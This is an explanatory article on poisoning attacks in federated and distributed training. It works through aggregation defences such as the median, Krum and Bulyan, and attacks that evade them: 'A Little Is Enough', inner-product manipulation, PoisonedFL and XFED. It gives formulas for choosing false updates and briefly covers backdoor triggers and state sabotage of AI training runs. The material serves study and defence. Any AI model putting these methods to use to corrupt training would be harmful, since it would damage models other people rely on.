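# Convergence-prevention attacks on federated and distributed training, and why servers detect them more easily than backdoors

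## What are convergence-prevention attacks and backdoors?

Distributed training means training one machine learning model on many computers at once. A server holds the shared model, and clients do most of the computing. Each client trains the model on its own data, or on its share of a common dataset, and sends its proposed changes to the server. In federated learning, a form of distributed training named in a 2016 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues, the raw data never leave the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists some commercial users: Google for next-word prediction in its Gboard phone keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

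The server does not watch the clients train, so a client can return anything. Attackers who control some of the clients can exploit this in two main ways. In a convergence-prevention attack, they send false updates so that the shared model never becomes accurate. Training converges when further rounds hardly change the model, ideally at a point where it makes few errors. In a backdoor attack, they teach the model to misbehave on inputs they choose and leave its other behaviour mostly unchanged. Many people consider convergence prevention the lesser worry because it gains the attacker little and the server can see it happening, but whether they are right depends largely on what the server can observe.

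### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers that can run from thousands to many billions. Training nudges these numbers in whatever direction lowers the model's error on examples. With many clients the nudging proceeds in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

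1. The server picks the clients for this round. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and works out its update, i.e., how far each parameter moved.
4. The clients return their updates, and the server combines them with an aggregation rule, usually the average.
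5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

As a formula, with the symbols of Shejwalkar and colleagues slightly simplified: if the server sends out parameters θ, and training on client k turns them into θₖ, then the client's update is uₖ = θₖ − θ. The server's new model is

θ_new = θ + η · A(u₁, …, uₙ)

where A is the aggregation rule, n is the number of clients in the round, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In some systems the clients send a gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) or the full list of new parameters instead. The server can apply the same aggregation rules to any of these.

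In the set-up that *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) studies, the server also tests the new model after every round. It measures main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly, and at the end it keeps the version that scored best. Phone systems tend to test later. According to Avent and colleagues, engineers typically let training run for a few days, then score the candidate models on standard datasets or on phones held back for testing. They release the chosen model in stages so that they can withdraw it if problems appear.

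The server therefore has two sources of evidence, the updates and the test scores, and it never sees the data used to compute an update. Some systems also hide individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only their sum.

### Data centres, institutions and phones

In a data centre, the clients (usually called workers) are machines in one cluster, typically between one and a thousand of them. The operator can shuffle the data so that all workers have similar shares, which makes honest updates similar too. Baruch and colleagues treat this similarity as a central assumption of distributed learning, because it makes the average of the updates a good estimate of the right step and makes an update far from the others look suspicious.

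Federated learning weakens the assumption because its data are heterogeneous, meaning they differ in kind between clients. A children's hospital in a group of general hospitals, or a phone whose owner writes in two languages, will send an honest update that looks unusual next to the rest. The server can therefore no longer treat an unusual update as a sign of an attack, and it cannot inspect the client's data to check.

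The number of clients also matters, because an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones yet do enormous harm in a group of ten institutions. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes cross-silo training, where the clients are organisations and usually number under a hundred, from cross-device training, where they are mostly mobile devices and can number in the millions. The survey by Avent and colleagues gives orders of magnitude for phones: a million or more devices in total, 50 to 5,000 in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no list of phones by name, but a bank or hospital has a known identity and can take part in every round.

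Some networks have no server, and peers exchange updates directly with their neighbours. These networks raise many of the same problems, with the added problem that nobody can look at all the updates together.

### Aggregation rules

Suppose the model has one parameter and five clients send updates for it. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −50. The average is −9.2, so the server takes a step about nine times too large in the wrong direction.

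Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this weakness exists whenever the server uses a weighted sum in which every client has nonzero weight. A single client that knows the other updates can then set the result to any value. For the plain average of n clients, it can produce the result U by sending n × U minus the sum of the other updates. Here that is 5 × (−9.2) − 4.0 = −50.

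Two of the alternatives, the median and the trimmed mean, come from ordinary statistics. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines them for each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median is the middle one of the clients' values. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the same fixed fraction of values from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.0, and the mean after dropping the highest and lowest values is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97.

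The trimmed mean has thrown out an honest 1.1 along with the −50, and so the false update still has a small effect: the four honest clients would have averaged 1.0. Some residue of this kind is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues show that, for a well-behaved class of problems with a single lowest point of error, no method whatsoever can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√s + 1/√(s·n)

where α is the fraction of bad clients, s is the number of examples that each client holds, and n is again the number of clients. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the price of the bad clients; it shrinks as each client brings more data, but adding clients does nothing for it if the bad fraction stays the same.

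Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates by the distance between them. The server first sets f, the number of bad clients it should withstand. It then scores each of the n updates by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and adopts only the update with the lowest score. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and −50, and f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours. The updates at 1.0 each score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the one at −50 scores about 5,192, so the server adopts 1.0.

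The server must count only near neighbours, because if it added up the distances to all the updates, two attackers could work together. One would send an extreme value that drags the centre of the group far away, and the other would place its update at the new centre and be selected. A variant, Multi-Krum, repeats the selection and averages the selected updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

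In a large model, the distance between two updates reveals little about how much any one parameter differs. Two honest updates that differ by 0.1 in each of a million parameters are 100 apart (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01). A false update could match one of them in every parameter but one, differ by 100 there, and be no further from it than the other honest update is. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) proposed Bulyan as a remedy. The server first repeatedly applies Krum or a similar rule, moving the selected update to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With seven clients (n = 7), one of them bad (f = 1), five updates reach the shortlist and three values enter each average.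 The bad update may well be among the five, but the median step will exclude a single extreme value from the average.

These protections have a downside even when nobody attacks. The last column below comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who used 1,000 clients with heterogeneous data to train a classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

| Rule | Result on the five updates | Fewest clients needed to withstand one bad client | Accuracy on CIFAR10, no attack |
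|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.2 | Never withstands one | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 3 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 3 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 5 | 46.9% |
| Bulyan | Too few clients | 7 | 81.1% |

Krum probably performs poorly because it keeps one client's update and discards the rest, which is wasteful when no client's data are typical of the whole. As of 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues knew of no deployed federated application that used anything but the average. Every other rule in the table requires the server to see individual updates, which plain secure aggregation prevents.

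### The two attacks and their many names

A convergence-prevention attack is more successful the further it lowers main-task accuracy below the baseline, which is the accuracy the model would have reached without the attackers. They do not care which inputs the model gets wrong.

A backdoor attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer on certain inputs while keeping main-task accuracy as high as possible, since a visibly broken model might never go into use. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. In one version, the attacker adds a small visual mark, called the trigger, to pictures of green cars during training, and the finished model makes the mistake only when the mark is present. In a "semantic" backdoor, the trigger is something that occurs naturally, such as the car's green color, so nobody has to tamper with the picture. The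 attacker measures success by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggering inputs on which the model gives the chosen answer.

The literature uses several names for each attack, and their meanings don't match exactly. The most common synonym for convergence prevention is "untargeted" attack or poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, uses "availability poisoning" only for attacks that degrade a model indiscriminately and so make it useless to everyone. In one early example it gives, attackers filled spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so that a spam filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail too.

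The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Engineers use it for any component that may output anything. Strictly, it describes what a client can do, whatever the client's purpose, so a Byzantine client could also plant a backdoor. In practice, most papers on Byzantine training are about convergence prevention. The term also covers honest breakdowns, so a bad update does not necessarily come from an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and a skewed division of the data among the machines as possible causes, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a deliberate untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure look the same for purposes of detection.

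Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, whereas Vassilev and colleagues separate them. For them, a targeted attack changes the output for a few particular inputs, and a backdoor changes it for any input that carries the trigger. The two main families of attack can also overlap. An attack could ruin the model for everyone except a small group of clients. Or an attacker might choose a trigger that happens to appear in every test image, and the backdoor would then make measured accuracy collapse.

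The terms data poisoning and model poisoning describe how the attacker interferes with training. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a client trains on, for instance by switching their labels, and the client then runs the training program as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the update itself after local training and before it reaches the server. Both methods can be used either to prevent convergence or to insert a backdoor. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, since a client can directly send any update that poisoned data would have produced. These terms aren't used consistently either. Baruch and colleagues give "data poisoning" as another name for backdooring, although in their own backdoor attack the corrupted clients send manipulated parameters.

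### The claim of 2019

In a February 2019 preprint, Baruch and colleagues call convergence prevention "not very interesting" for two reasons. They argue that the attacker gains no future benefit from it, and that the server is aware of the attack and will probably act against it in any real deployment, for example by blocking subsets of the workers and observing what happens to the training. They make this remark in a background section, without an experiment or reference to support it, to explain why backdoors deserve more attention than they had been getting. Later in the same paper, they demonstrate a convergence-prevention attack.

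Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics because it causes a large drop in them. But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning partly because they think it can affect many clients and go undetected for a long time. Both could be right if Vassilev and colleagues are describing a collapse in performance, while Shejwalkar and colleagues are describing a loss of a few points.

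The first reason, about benefit, concerns the attacker's motives. The second combines three tasks that a server may manage separately: noticing a fault, tracing it, and limiting the damage. A server might notice a fault without ever tracing it, or use a median to limit the damage without ever learning that there was an attack.

1. Noticing: can the server tell that the model is worse than it should be? A low test score is only informative next to some idea of the baseline accuracy, and a server that trains a model for a new task may not have one.

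2. Attribution: can the server work out which clients caused the fault? The test score belongs to the combined model and identifies nobody. Blocking subsets of clients is a way of finding out, but it takes extra rounds of training and presupposes clients that the server can recognise from one round to the next.

3. Repair: can the server still end up with a good model? Excluding a client prevents further damage, but the effect of its earlier updates remains in the shared parameters until the server trains it away or returns to an earlier version.

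## How can a minority of clients stop a model from learning?

If the server averages the updates, a single client can do it, as the −50 in the earlier example showed. Blanchard and colleagues have a short proof that covers any weighted sum. Suppose the server computes

A(u₁, …, uₙ) = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ

with no weight λ equal to zero, and client n wants the result to be U. It sends

uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ

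When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, they cancel, leaving only U. The server could protect itself by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it already knew which client was bad.

A client must know what the others are sending to control the server's average exactly, but it can overwhelm the average without knowing this by sending a huge update. If one of 1,000 clients sends an update a million times as long as an honest one, the average will be about a thousand times too long and point almost exactly where the attacker wants. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all withstand this attack, so attackers who face them have to use updates that look more or less normal.

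### Noise and reversed updates

The simplest way to spoil an update is to add random noise to it. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), the attackers add noise with a mean and variance of 0.1. Random changes in different rounds tend to cancel out, and training tolerates a fair amount of noise. Honest updates are already noisy because each client sees only some of the data, and Baruch and colleagues cite work showing that a little noise helps a model converge. Noise must therefore be large to do much harm, and large noise stands out in a model with many parameters. With a million parameters, the noise in the 2023 study would move an update by about 330 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.11, where 0.11 is the average squared size of one draw). The two honest updates in the earlier million-parameter example were only 100 apart.

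A client can aim its attack better by computing an honest update and flipping its sign, which pushes the model towards more errors. But if 20% of the clients do this while all the honest ones send the same update u, the average is 0.8u − 0.2u = 0.6u, and training continues in the right direction at 60% of its normal speed. To halt training, the attackers must make their reversed updates four times as long as the honest ones, and to drive the model backwards they must make them even longer. The server can detect them by this extra length. When Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum, it withstood their strongest attacker, which sent a greatly lengthened reversed update.

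Attackers do not need long update vectors to defeat Krum. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out that earlier guarantees limited the distance between the server's result and the true gradient, but training requires the two to point in broadly the same direction, so their inner product must not be negative. Towards the end of training, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, and a result can then lie very close to it while pointing the opposite way. Attacks that exploit this are called inner-product manipulation.

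Two small examples from the paper show how it works with a single parameter:

- Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three bad workers all send −0.1. Under Krum each score covers four neighbours. The bad updates score 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so the server adopts −0.1 and steps the wrong way.
- Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two bad workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1. This is an honest worker's value, but it has the wrong sign.

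For the median, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta also proved how small the true gradient must be before this can happen systematically. With 13 honest workers and 12 bad ones, it is enough for the gradient for each parameter to be below σ/√12, or about 0.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values (roughly, their typical distance from the mean). The gradient shrinks during training, but the disagreement between honest workers never quite disappears, so the condition is eventually met and the median becomes more vulnerable as the model improves.

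They then trained a CIFAR10 classifier on 25 workers. In every round, a new random selection of workers sent the honest mean gradient multiplied by a negative number. With 12 bad workers, training under the median failed, and it stalled even when the bad workers sent only zeros. With 11 bad workers, training under Krum failed when the reversed gradient was as long as the honest mean or shorter, but succeeded when it was ten times as long, which fits Blanchard and colleagues' earlier result. In theory, these are the most bad workers each rule can tolerate out of 25, so the experiment shows that the rules fail at their stated limits, but not how they perform against only a few bad workers.

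### Hiding inside the honest spread

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* does not need to reverse anything. Honest workers train on different examples, so for any one parameter their values scatter around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. Baruch and colleagues assume that the scatter follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Every bad worker then sends

μ + zσ

for each parameter, using that parameter's own μ and σ and the same z throughout. With z = 1, no single value looks odd, because about one honest worker in six lies even further out on the same side. The oddity is that every parameter deviates in the same direction, and a server that examines one parameter at a time cannot see this.

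Measuring the distance between whole updates does not help much either. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) proves that, if z is small enough, the false update can lie closer to the true average than an honest one does. In a model with a million parameters and σ = 1 for each, a typical honest update is about 1,000 from the mean and about 1,414 from any other honest update. A false update with z = 1 is also about 1,000 from the mean and 1,414 from the honest updates. But if ten bad workers send the same false update, each has nine exact copies at distance zero, which gives it a better Krum score than any honest worker. A server could easily check for such duplicates, but Krum does not penalize them.

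The attack does its damage by pushing the model in the same direction every round. Honest workers' deviations largely cancel over time, because a worker that is above the mean for a given parameter in one round may be below it in the next. If 12 of 51 workers send values at z = 1.5, even a plain average moves by 0.35σ per round. Over 100 rounds these pushes add up to 35σ, while the random errors of the 39 honest workers add up to only about 1.2σ. The model will not move that far, since honest workers start each round from the displaced model and pull it back, but they have to keep doing so for as long as the attack lasts. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) notes that the attacker can steadily accumulate errors while passing for a benign client.

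The attackers do not need to spy on other workers. They can let their own workers train honestly, estimate μ and σ from the results, and send the false values instead. It is less clear whether Baruch and colleagues did this in their experiments, which NeurIPS published in December 2019. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the evaluation did not state whether the bad workers could see everyone's data. If they could, the reviewer wrote, nothing would support the claim that the attack works without such knowledge.

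### How far out can the false value be?

Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the false value becomes the median. Their example has 24 bad workers out of 50. If two honest workers lie beyond the false value, then 26 of the 50 values are at or beyond it, which is a majority, and so the false value is the median. In general the attackers need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest workers on the far side, where n is the number of workers, f is the number of bad ones, and the brackets mean rounding down. The preprint of February 2019 takes the largest z for which

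Φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below μ + zσ. In the example the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, and z is 1.75.

This formula wrongly treats all 50 workers as though they followed the bell curve, when the 24 attackers all sit at a single point. At z = 1.75, 4% of the 26 honest workers should lie further out, which is about one worker, but the attackers need two. In the same set of NeurIPS reviews, the fraction is (n − f − s)/(n − f), which counts only honest workers, and both *Byzantines can also Learn from History* and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) use this later form. The fraction is then 24/26, or about 0.92, and z falls to about 1.43.

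The difference is modest when nearly half the workers are bad. It matters more for the numbers in the preprint's experiments, which use 51 workers:

| Bad workers | z by the preprint's formula | z by the later formula | z in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 (worked example) | 1.75 | 1.43 | None |
| 12 of 51 (MNIST) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| About 10 of 51 (CIFAR10) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1 |

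MNIST is a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The experiments used a value well beyond what either formula allows. Baruch and colleagues apparently took 1.75 from the worked example, which has twice as many bad workers, and reduced it to 1.5 to leave some room for error.

### What happened to the two image classifiers

To learn how much displacement a model can bear, Baruch and colleagues first shifted the parameters of all 51 workers, with the server simply averaging them. The best test accuracy that each model reached was as follows:

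| Shift applied to every worker | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. Baruch and colleagues think accuracy drops more on CIFAR10 because it is the harder task. Honest workers' updates vary more, so σ is larger and a shift of 1σ does more damage.

They then ran the attack itself on CIFAR10, with 20% of the workers malicious and z = 1. They report that accuracy "dropped by" the percentages below, which must be relative drops, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%.

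| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes false updates. With a fifth of the workers displaced by 1σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. Krum does not dilute them, because the server adopts one update whole, and it kept choosing a false one. If the server always adopts a false update at 1σ, the model should do about as well as one whose workers are all shifted by 1σ. The accuracies are consistent with this, at 20% under Krum and 20.9% with all workers shifted. Even with only 5% of the workers bad, accuracy under Krum dropped by 33%.

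Bulyan falls between Krum and plain averaging. Its first stage discards some of the honest updates, so bad updates can make up a larger share of the shortlist than of the original group. In the MNIST experiment, with 12 bad workers in 51, up to 12 of the 27 updates on the shortlist can be bad. The rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with Krum worst and plain averaging best.

Averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the server's aggregation rule could use one worker for the crude attack on averaging and the rest for the subtle one.

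The mismatch in z does not invalidate the measured losses, but it means they apply at 1σ and 1.5σ and do not test the formula. If 12 of 51 workers are bad and the honest values follow a bell curve, the median can move by at most about 0.36σ on average, however extreme the false values are. So the false values in the MNIST experiment were probably not the median for most parameters.

False values can do harm even when none of them is the median. The version of the trimmed mean in these experiments averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. On CIFAR10 that is 31 values, which would include most of the ten false values at 1σ if the honest values follow a bell curve. The result would then move by nearly 0.5σ, over twice as far as the plain average. For MNIST, the same calculation predicts that the server would drop nearly all the false values at 1.5σ. The trimmed mean still did worse than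 averaging there, so the honest workers' values probably didn't follow a bell curve closely.

*FedSECA* (2024), which concerns small groups of institutions, reports that "A Little Is Enough" was ineffective in that setting when the formula was used to compute z from the number of clients, and instead sets z by hand to about 1. The value of z is therefore worth checking when a paper reports that a defence withstands the attack.

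Judging by its abstract, the published version of the paper puts more weight on disagreement between workers. Baruch and colleagues write there that honest gradients vary enough for the attack to work even on MNIST, and that fewer than 25% of the workers can degrade accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR10 and the harder CIFAR100. Another NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail when the conditions they assume don't hold.

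Blanchard and colleagues' proof that Krum is robust requires the true gradient to be long compared with the typical error of an honest worker's gradient. With 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, their formula requires it to be over 23 times as long as that error. Workers can reduce the error by computing each gradient from more examples, but it falls only with the square root of the number of examples, and the true gradient shrinks as training proceeds. The condition will therefore almost certainly stop holding during training, so a server can't rely on the proof for the whole run.

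### Attacks that cancel themselves and attacks that add up

The more honest gradients vary, the further an attacker can shift its own without standing out, but workers can reduce this variation by averaging over time. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposes that each worker send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each round and the errors in different rounds are independent, the standard deviation of the honest values falls to about 23% of its former size. Averaging does not shrink a steady bias, so a false value that used to be 1.5 standard deviations from the honest mean is now about 6.5 away, and the attacker must make the bias much smaller to stay hidden.

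An attack can lose its effect if it keeps changing direction. Many attacks recalculate the most damaging update each round, so they might raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next, undoing the first change. When the server uses a robust aggregation rule, each push is already weak, and little may be left after they cancel.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, trained a model on MNIST with the trimmed mean as the server's rule and measured the share of parameters for which the false updates reversed direction from one round to the next. Random directions would give a share of 50%. In one existing attack, which pulls the model towards another, randomly chosen model, the share was always above 35%. In a second, which tries to push the result as far off course as possible in each round, it was around 10% for nearly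 the first 1,000 rounds, and the model had a high error rate during that time. The share then rose above 40%, and the model recovered even though the attack continued.

If accuracy dips and then recovers on its own, the dip might look like ordinary fluctuation to a server watching its test scores. The server could end up with a good model without having detected or stopped any attacker.

Xie, Fang and Gong's own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this cancellation by pushing each parameter in the same direction throughout training. The attackers choose up or down for each parameter at random, once. This works because a model that moves far enough in almost any random direction ends up close to random guessing. The server sends the shared model to every client, so the attackers can check whether it seems to be moving in the chosen direction and adjust the size of the push accordingly. They do not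 need to know the server's aggregation rule or see anything from the genuine clients.

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and, by default, 240 fake ones, or one in six of the total. The server picked a tenth of the clients at random for each round. The five datasets were MNIST, CIFAR10, a set of clothing images, a set of handwritten character images and a set of shopping records. Xie, Fang and Gong tested the plain average and eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, on each dataset, making 45 combinations. The attack raised the error rate in all 45, by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of them the model did no better, or barely better, than guessing.

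These results are much worse for the server than those of 2019, even though the attackers knew less. But the attackers controlled a large number of clients, which a real attacker may or may not be able to do. A model that guesses at random is also easy to notice. Xie, Fang and Gong expect that people would eventually abandon such a model, and they describe the result as denial of service.

The server could also look for attackers whose updates keep a constant direction, since genuine clients change direction far more often. Xie, Fang and Gong built a detector that looks for clients whose updates keep the same pattern of increases and decreases, but found that attackers could evade it by varying a small part of the pattern each round, which weakened the attack only slightly. Such a detector also needs clients that take part repeatedly, which phones seldom do.

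### Attackers who do not talk to each other

Most of these attacks assume that the malicious clients cooperate. In "A Little Is Enough", they pool what they know to estimate how much honest updates vary, then all send the same update. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this is unrealistic on a large scale. In a federation of a million phones, attackers who need 20% of the clients would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, probably through a central command server. Firewalls could detect the traffic, and shutting down the command server could end the attack. Attackers can avoid breaking into phones by using fake clients, as in PoisonedFL, but the federation's server may be able to screen these out by verifying that its clients are real devices.

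In XFED, each malicious client works alone. It computes an honest update from its own data, then adds a disturbance in a direction fixed beforehand. It uses the sequence of shared models it has received to judge how large the disturbance can be. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that spreads to many phones, waits until a phone takes part in federated learning, and then alters the phone's updates without contacting anyone. They report that in tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences, five of them aggregation rules, and did more damage than six existing attacks.

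Mouri and colleagues use "without coordination" to mean only that the clients exchange no information while preparing their updates. The clients have still in effect agreed on a plan in advance, because the same malware gives every infected phone the same goal and instructions. The lack of communication matters to the server because there are no messages between attackers to intercept, and the false updates need not be identical, since each starts from a different phone's honest update.

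Mouri and colleagues concede that a server can reduce the damage if it has a small, trustworthy dataset to compare the updates against. They object that holding such data goes against the principle that data stay with the clients, but a server that could collect suitable examples from elsewhere would not have that problem.

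## Does the attacker gain anything?

Attackers must spend effort or money to obtain clients, so the threat from convergence prevention depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to attempt it. The following reasoning expands on Baruch and colleagues' argument that nobody does. The attack leaves the server with a model that performs badly. The company running the server discovers this in testing and does not release the model. The attacker has then put a lot of effort into a model that nobody uses and that gives the attacker no control over anything. A backdoor, by contrast, starts to benefit the attacker when the model goes into use. An attacker who plants one in a malware detector can get any program past the detector by adding the trigger, for as long as the detector stays in service.

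Attackers who want to use the model gain nothing by preventing it from converging. But some people would be content for it to fail, and others would profit from a model that is only slightly worse, which the company may well release.

### Rivals

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a dishonest company could gain an advantage by lowering the accuracy of a competitor's model by a few percentage points. In their example, a classifier for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and 78–82% with one, depending on how many clients the attacker controls. The competitor has never seen the model reach 85%, so it assumes the lower accuracy is the best it can get and releases the model. The dishonest company then benefits for as long as the model is in use, much as a backdoor attacker would.

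This works only if customers react to a difference that the provider has missed. Customers might do so, because they can try both services and choose the one that makes fewer mistakes, but the provider can try its rival's service too. The rival would also pay for the attack and take all the legal risk, while every other company in the market shared the benefit. The motive is therefore probably weak unless the market has only two serious competitors.

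Rivals can also belong to the same federation, as when competing banks train a model together. A bank that sabotaged the shared model would handicap the others and could quietly rely on its own model. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among institutions, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. When they tried data poisoning in this setting, it had no effect, even when the server simply averaged the members' updates.

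### Saboteurs

An attacker who wants a project to fail succeeds if its owner abandons the model. Xie, Fang and Gong expect PoisonedFL to cause a denial of service, in which case the owner would lose the computing time, the work and the intended use of the model. Something similar happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations with users. According to Vassilev and colleagues, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft immediately took it down. The users gained no lasting control and presumably did it for amusement.

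An extortionist could demand money to stop an attack. Detection would help this attacker, because the victim will not pay until it notices the attack. But the victim must also believe that paying is cheaper than blocking clients or pausing the training. Pausing may do little harm in the short run. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model in use on people's phones is separate from the one in training, so the existing product would keep working. An attacker who already controls many phones could probably extort more by locking the owners' files.

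Governments may have the strongest motive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend an argument that Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect that a state whose rival is close to building AI far beyond human ability will see this as a danger to its survival and threaten to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. The saboteur would gain by delaying its rival and would have no use for the model. It might not mind being detected either, since Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival notices. They also think the threat of sabotage deters even if nobody can establish who carried out the attack.

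This gives states a reason to wreck a training run, but not necessarily by sending false updates. The weaknesses Hendrycks and Khoja list are lax security at AI companies, fragile hardware supply chains, and data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. The company owns the worker machines in such a data centre, so a foreign state would have to break in before it could send a false update. Once inside, it could tamper with the code or data instead.

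A 2024 case involved inside access of this kind, although the alleged motive was personal. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reported that the company denied the damage exceeded $10 million and said its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected. The intern had worked in its advertising technology team, not in its AI Lab.

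ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called the sum unusual for a case against an intern. According to the South China Morning Post (2024), an internal disciplinary notice accused him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's training because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance acknowledged a significant waste of resources but disputed rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July, shortly before the dismissal.

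If the company's account is right, somebody spoiled a training run out of resentment, with no prospect of controlling the resulting model. But he was an insider rather than a client, and he allegedly changed the code itself. Median aggregation and Krum don't protect against someone who can edit the training program.

### Models that guard something

An attacker can gain directly from a worse model if the model is there to keep the attacker out. The earliest known poisoning attack, from 2006, was of this type. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers generated suspicious network traffic with misleading regularities that confused a program that learns to recognise computer worms. The spam filter attack described earlier aimed to make the filter unusable by causing it to block legitimate mail. People who keep losing real mail will eventually switch the filter off, and then the spam gets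 through.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on models that detect hacking in industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour drifts over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the engineers collect this data, so that the detector learns to accept such signals and later misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues class this as availability poisoning, but the attacker needs the detector to stay in use and fail in one particular way, which makes the attack rather similar to a backdoor.

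Criminals have tried this outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their other malicious emails would get through. In another case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family.

None of these systems was federated, and the attackers supplied bad data rather than false updates. But attackers would have the same motive against a spam filter trained across phones or a fraud detector trained across banks. The gain would last only until the operator noticed and restored an earlier version of the model.

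### Payment for updates

Some clients may send false updates without wanting the model to fail. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) notes that training uses computing power and memory and carries some risk to privacy, so clients may not take part unless they are paid. It adds that most existing payment schemes assume honest clients. Once a server pays for updates, a client can skip the training and still try to collect the money.

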